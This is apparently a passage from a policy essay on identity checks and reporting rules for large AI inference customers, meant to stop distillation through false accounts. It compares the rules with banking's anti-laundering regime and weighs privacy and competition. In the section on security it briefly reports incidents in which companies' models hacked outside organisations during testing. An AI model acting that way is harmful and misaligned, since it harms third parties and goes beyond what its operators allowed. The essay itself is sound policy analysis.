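A rule for large inference users in general would need to define "large". Spending is the easiest measure, since every provider sends bills. At the prices and mix of input and output used earlier for Kimi K3, a million tokens costs about $6, so a threshold of $10,000 a month would equal about 1.7 billion tokens. But if the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to ten-fold a year, the same $10,000 would buy 8 to 17 billion tokens a year later. Unless the threshold kept being lowered, users could buy more tokens each year without reaching it. American banking had the reverse problem, because the threshold for reporting cash transactions stayed at $10,000 for decades while inflation pushed more and more ordinary transactions over it.

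A threshold set in tokens isn't affected by prices, but it counts a token from a weak model the same as one from the best model available. A regulator could apply the rule only to models above a certain level of ability, though it would then need to test models and update the list of those covered.

Compute providers cannot count their customers' tokens, so a rule for them would have to use chip-hours. A chip-hour threshold is hard to align with a token threshold. At 660 tokens per second per chip, a cluster of H100s running Kimi K3 would need about 420 chip-hours to generate a billion tokens, which would cost around $840 in rent. An equivalent threshold would require compute providers to check almost every business that rented a single AI chip for a few weeks. A higher, more practical threshold would let some customers avoid the token threshold by running an open-weight model on rented chips.

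A customer's behaviour is closer than their usage volume to what a regulator cares about. A provider could look for false identities, linked accounts or repeated attempts to extract a model's reasoning, whatever the volume. But interpreting behaviour requires judgement, because honest customers can behave oddly. Dishonest customers can also learn which patterns to avoid.

Both the Cloud Security Act and H.R. 8283 would send the reports to the Commerce Department, which handles export controls. That suits reports about Chinese companies using false accounts, but the department is a less obvious place to report an American fraudster who uses a model to write phishing emails. Reports about crime could go to the police, and unusual findings about a model's dangerous abilities could go to CAISI, which already tests models.

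A rule that made customers explain how they use a model would also create a conflict of interest, because model providers compete with many of their own customers. A start-up selling a coding assistant may not want to describe its plans to a company that also sells one. It could instead give the explanation to a regulator, or to a compliance team at the provider that is barred from sharing it with product staff.

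Resellers raise a similar problem. If they had to give the provider their customer lists, the provider could approach those customers directly. Resellers could instead check customers themselves, keep the records and produce them only for an investigation. This protects their business, but it relies on resellers being honest when they earn money from every account they accept.

### Five customers under one rule

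Suppose a country adopted the following rule for model providers:

- Above 1 billion tokens a month, the provider verifies the customer's legal identity and owners.
- Above 100 billion tokens a month, the customer also explains what it uses the tokens for.
- Resellers apply the same checks to their own customers and produce the records when an investigator asks.
- The provider reports a customer to the government only if it finds specific signs of fraud or misuse, at any volume.

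The provider must count accounts as one customer if it has good evidence that the same person or company controls them. The table applies the rule to five invented customers.

| Customer | Tokens a month | Identity check | Explanation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App with 2.6 million users | 115 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| University with 30,000 users | 4.5 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Reseller with 10,000 customers | 200 billion | Yes | Yes | Only if it hides or ignores fraud |
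| Company running 2,000 agents | 440 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory collecting training data through 1,000 false accounts | 5 billion | Only if the provider links the accounts | No | Only if the provider links the accounts |

The app could reach this size quickly. With 20,000 users each using 1,500 tokens a day, it would use 0.9 billion tokens a month. If its users doubled every month, it would pass the first level within a month and the second within seven. A rule that treated sudden growth as suspicious would flag the app repeatedly just because it was gaining users. Under the tiered rule, its founders would show their company documents once and later explain what the app does.

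The university is easy to identify, and the provider does not need its students' names. Its researchers could still cause a false alarm, because a group studying distillation might send thousands of similar requests aimed at one skill, as a company copying the model would. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by letting researchers register their projects in advance. 何 reports that experts want H.R. 8283 to explicitly protect safety research and open-source development.

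The reseller is the hardest of the five to supervise. A distiller who wanted 5 billion tokens could buy them through 250 accounts of 20 million each, the same size as the reseller's average customer. Each account would fall far below the threshold for an identity check. Only the reseller could see that the accounts shared a payment card, and if it chose not to report this, the provider would have to find the pattern in the requests themselves.

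The company with 2,000 agents uses the most tokens, but high usage is not evidence of wrongdoing. If each agent uses 10 million tokens on each of 22 working days, the monthly bill is about $2.6 million. The company could instead rent about 800 H100s and run Kimi K3 at the same pace for about $1.2 million a month, before paying engineers to keep the system working. The savings already give it a reason to leave its inference provider, and an intrusive rule would add another. A compute provider could easily identify a customer renting 800 chips, but it would not see what the agents were doing.

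The laboratory is the most important customer for the rule to identify, but usage volume barely helps to identify it. Each of its accounts uses 5 million tokens a month, worth about $30. Requiring identity checks at that level of use would also cover many individual programmers.

Alibaba's campaign was far larger but would also have stayed below the first level. Even with a threshold of 100 million tokens, it could have kept up its peak rate by using about 9,000 accounts, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. One reseller had already managed more than twice that many accounts.

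A rule that automatically reported everyone above 100 billion tokens would therefore give the government the names of the app, the reseller and the agent company, but not the laboratory's. Identity checks at high volumes are easier to defend than automatic reports, because they are a small burden on large honest customers and give investigators a verified name if something goes wrong. To catch distillers, a provider would mainly have to link accounts and act on suspicious behaviour, as some already do without being legally required to.

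### What banking's experience suggests

Egan and Heim based their know-your-customer scheme for compute on banking, where such duties have existed for decades with mixed results. Financial reports are useful to investigators. In 2023, the criminal investigation branch of the US tax agency said that over 83 per cent of the cases it had recently recommended for prosecution had a main suspect named in such a report. But this figure does not show how many cases began with a report, since agents may have looked up the suspect after opening the case.

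The rules have achieved much less relative to the total amount of money laundered. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities had seized less than 1 per cent of it. The rules may have deterred some criminals, which seizure figures don't measure. Still, the estimate gives little reason to think that reporting stops most laundering.

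The reports also contain a lot of noise. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the institute wants lighter rules and police can use a report without contacting the bank. But banks face heavy penalties for missing a suspicious customer and few for reporting an innocent one, so they have good reason to report too much. Mandatory reports about inference would probably create the same incentive.

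The analogy is weaker still for inference, because a launderer usually needs a regulated bank at some point, while someone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without any provider. Speed also matters more, because authorities can sometimes recover laundered money years later, but a laboratory that has trained a model on copied text keeps the benefit and may already have published the weights. However, unlike police reading old bank reports, model providers can cut off a suspicious customer immediately.

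### Security, privacy and competition

Supporters of action against distillation mostly argue from national security. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says that distilling American models lets China get round export controls on chips. Representative George Whitesides, who co-sponsored the October bill, said that each month the United States keeps its progress from China is a month to build safeguards. Hansen makes a similar case and cites incidents in 2026 when American companies' models hacked outside organisations during testing. A ban on distillation would not have prevented those incidents, and extra time helps only if American companies use it to make their own models safer.

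Representative Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, told Johnson that distillation could let rivals stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. That ten- to twenty-fold saving looks too high next to Epoch AI's estimate for broad ability, though Epoch's estimate covers only compute. A smaller saving could still justify a modest rule, but it would be a weaker argument for harsh sanctions.

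Others would leave distillation itself legal. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that every AI laboratory uses it and that a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban would also protect two or three leading companies to the detriment of all other developers. Fedasiuk would instead sanction laboratories for industrial-scale fraud, and thinks the government already has the legal powers to do so. Fraud seems the better target, since it is easier to prove that a customer used a false identity than to prove what they planned to do with the model's answers.

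American companies are also in an awkward position because many authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. The lawsuits do not excuse the use of false accounts, but they make it harder to argue that a general rule against learning from someone else's output is fair.

Checking customers is proportionally more expensive for small accounts and small providers. If a full ownership check costs $100, that is less than 2 per cent of one month's bill for a customer at the 1-billion-token level, but five months' revenue from a customer who spends $20 a month. A provider also needs lawyers, software and trained staff before it checks anyone. Large companies can spread those costs over millions of customers, while a small company that hosts open-weight models cannot. Exempting small providers would reduce the burden, but distillers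 and criminals would then know which providers to use.

Privacy is a stronger objection to reports than to identity checks. A bank transfer reveals an amount and a recipient, while a log of prompts can reveal a patient's illness or a lawyer's strategy. The first report could be limited to the customer's name, volume and pattern of use, with a court order required before the government could see the text. This would slow investigators down, which is a drawback when a campaign can collect millions of answers in a few days.

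Customers who dislike these rules can also switch providers. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Kimi K3 is already a cheaper alternative, available from many hosts. People with something to hide have the strongest reason to switch, so strict rules could improve American providers' records of honest customers while driving dishonest ones away. The rules would most affect customers who need the best closed models, including laboratories that want to distil them, but would lose much of this effect if open-weight models caught up.
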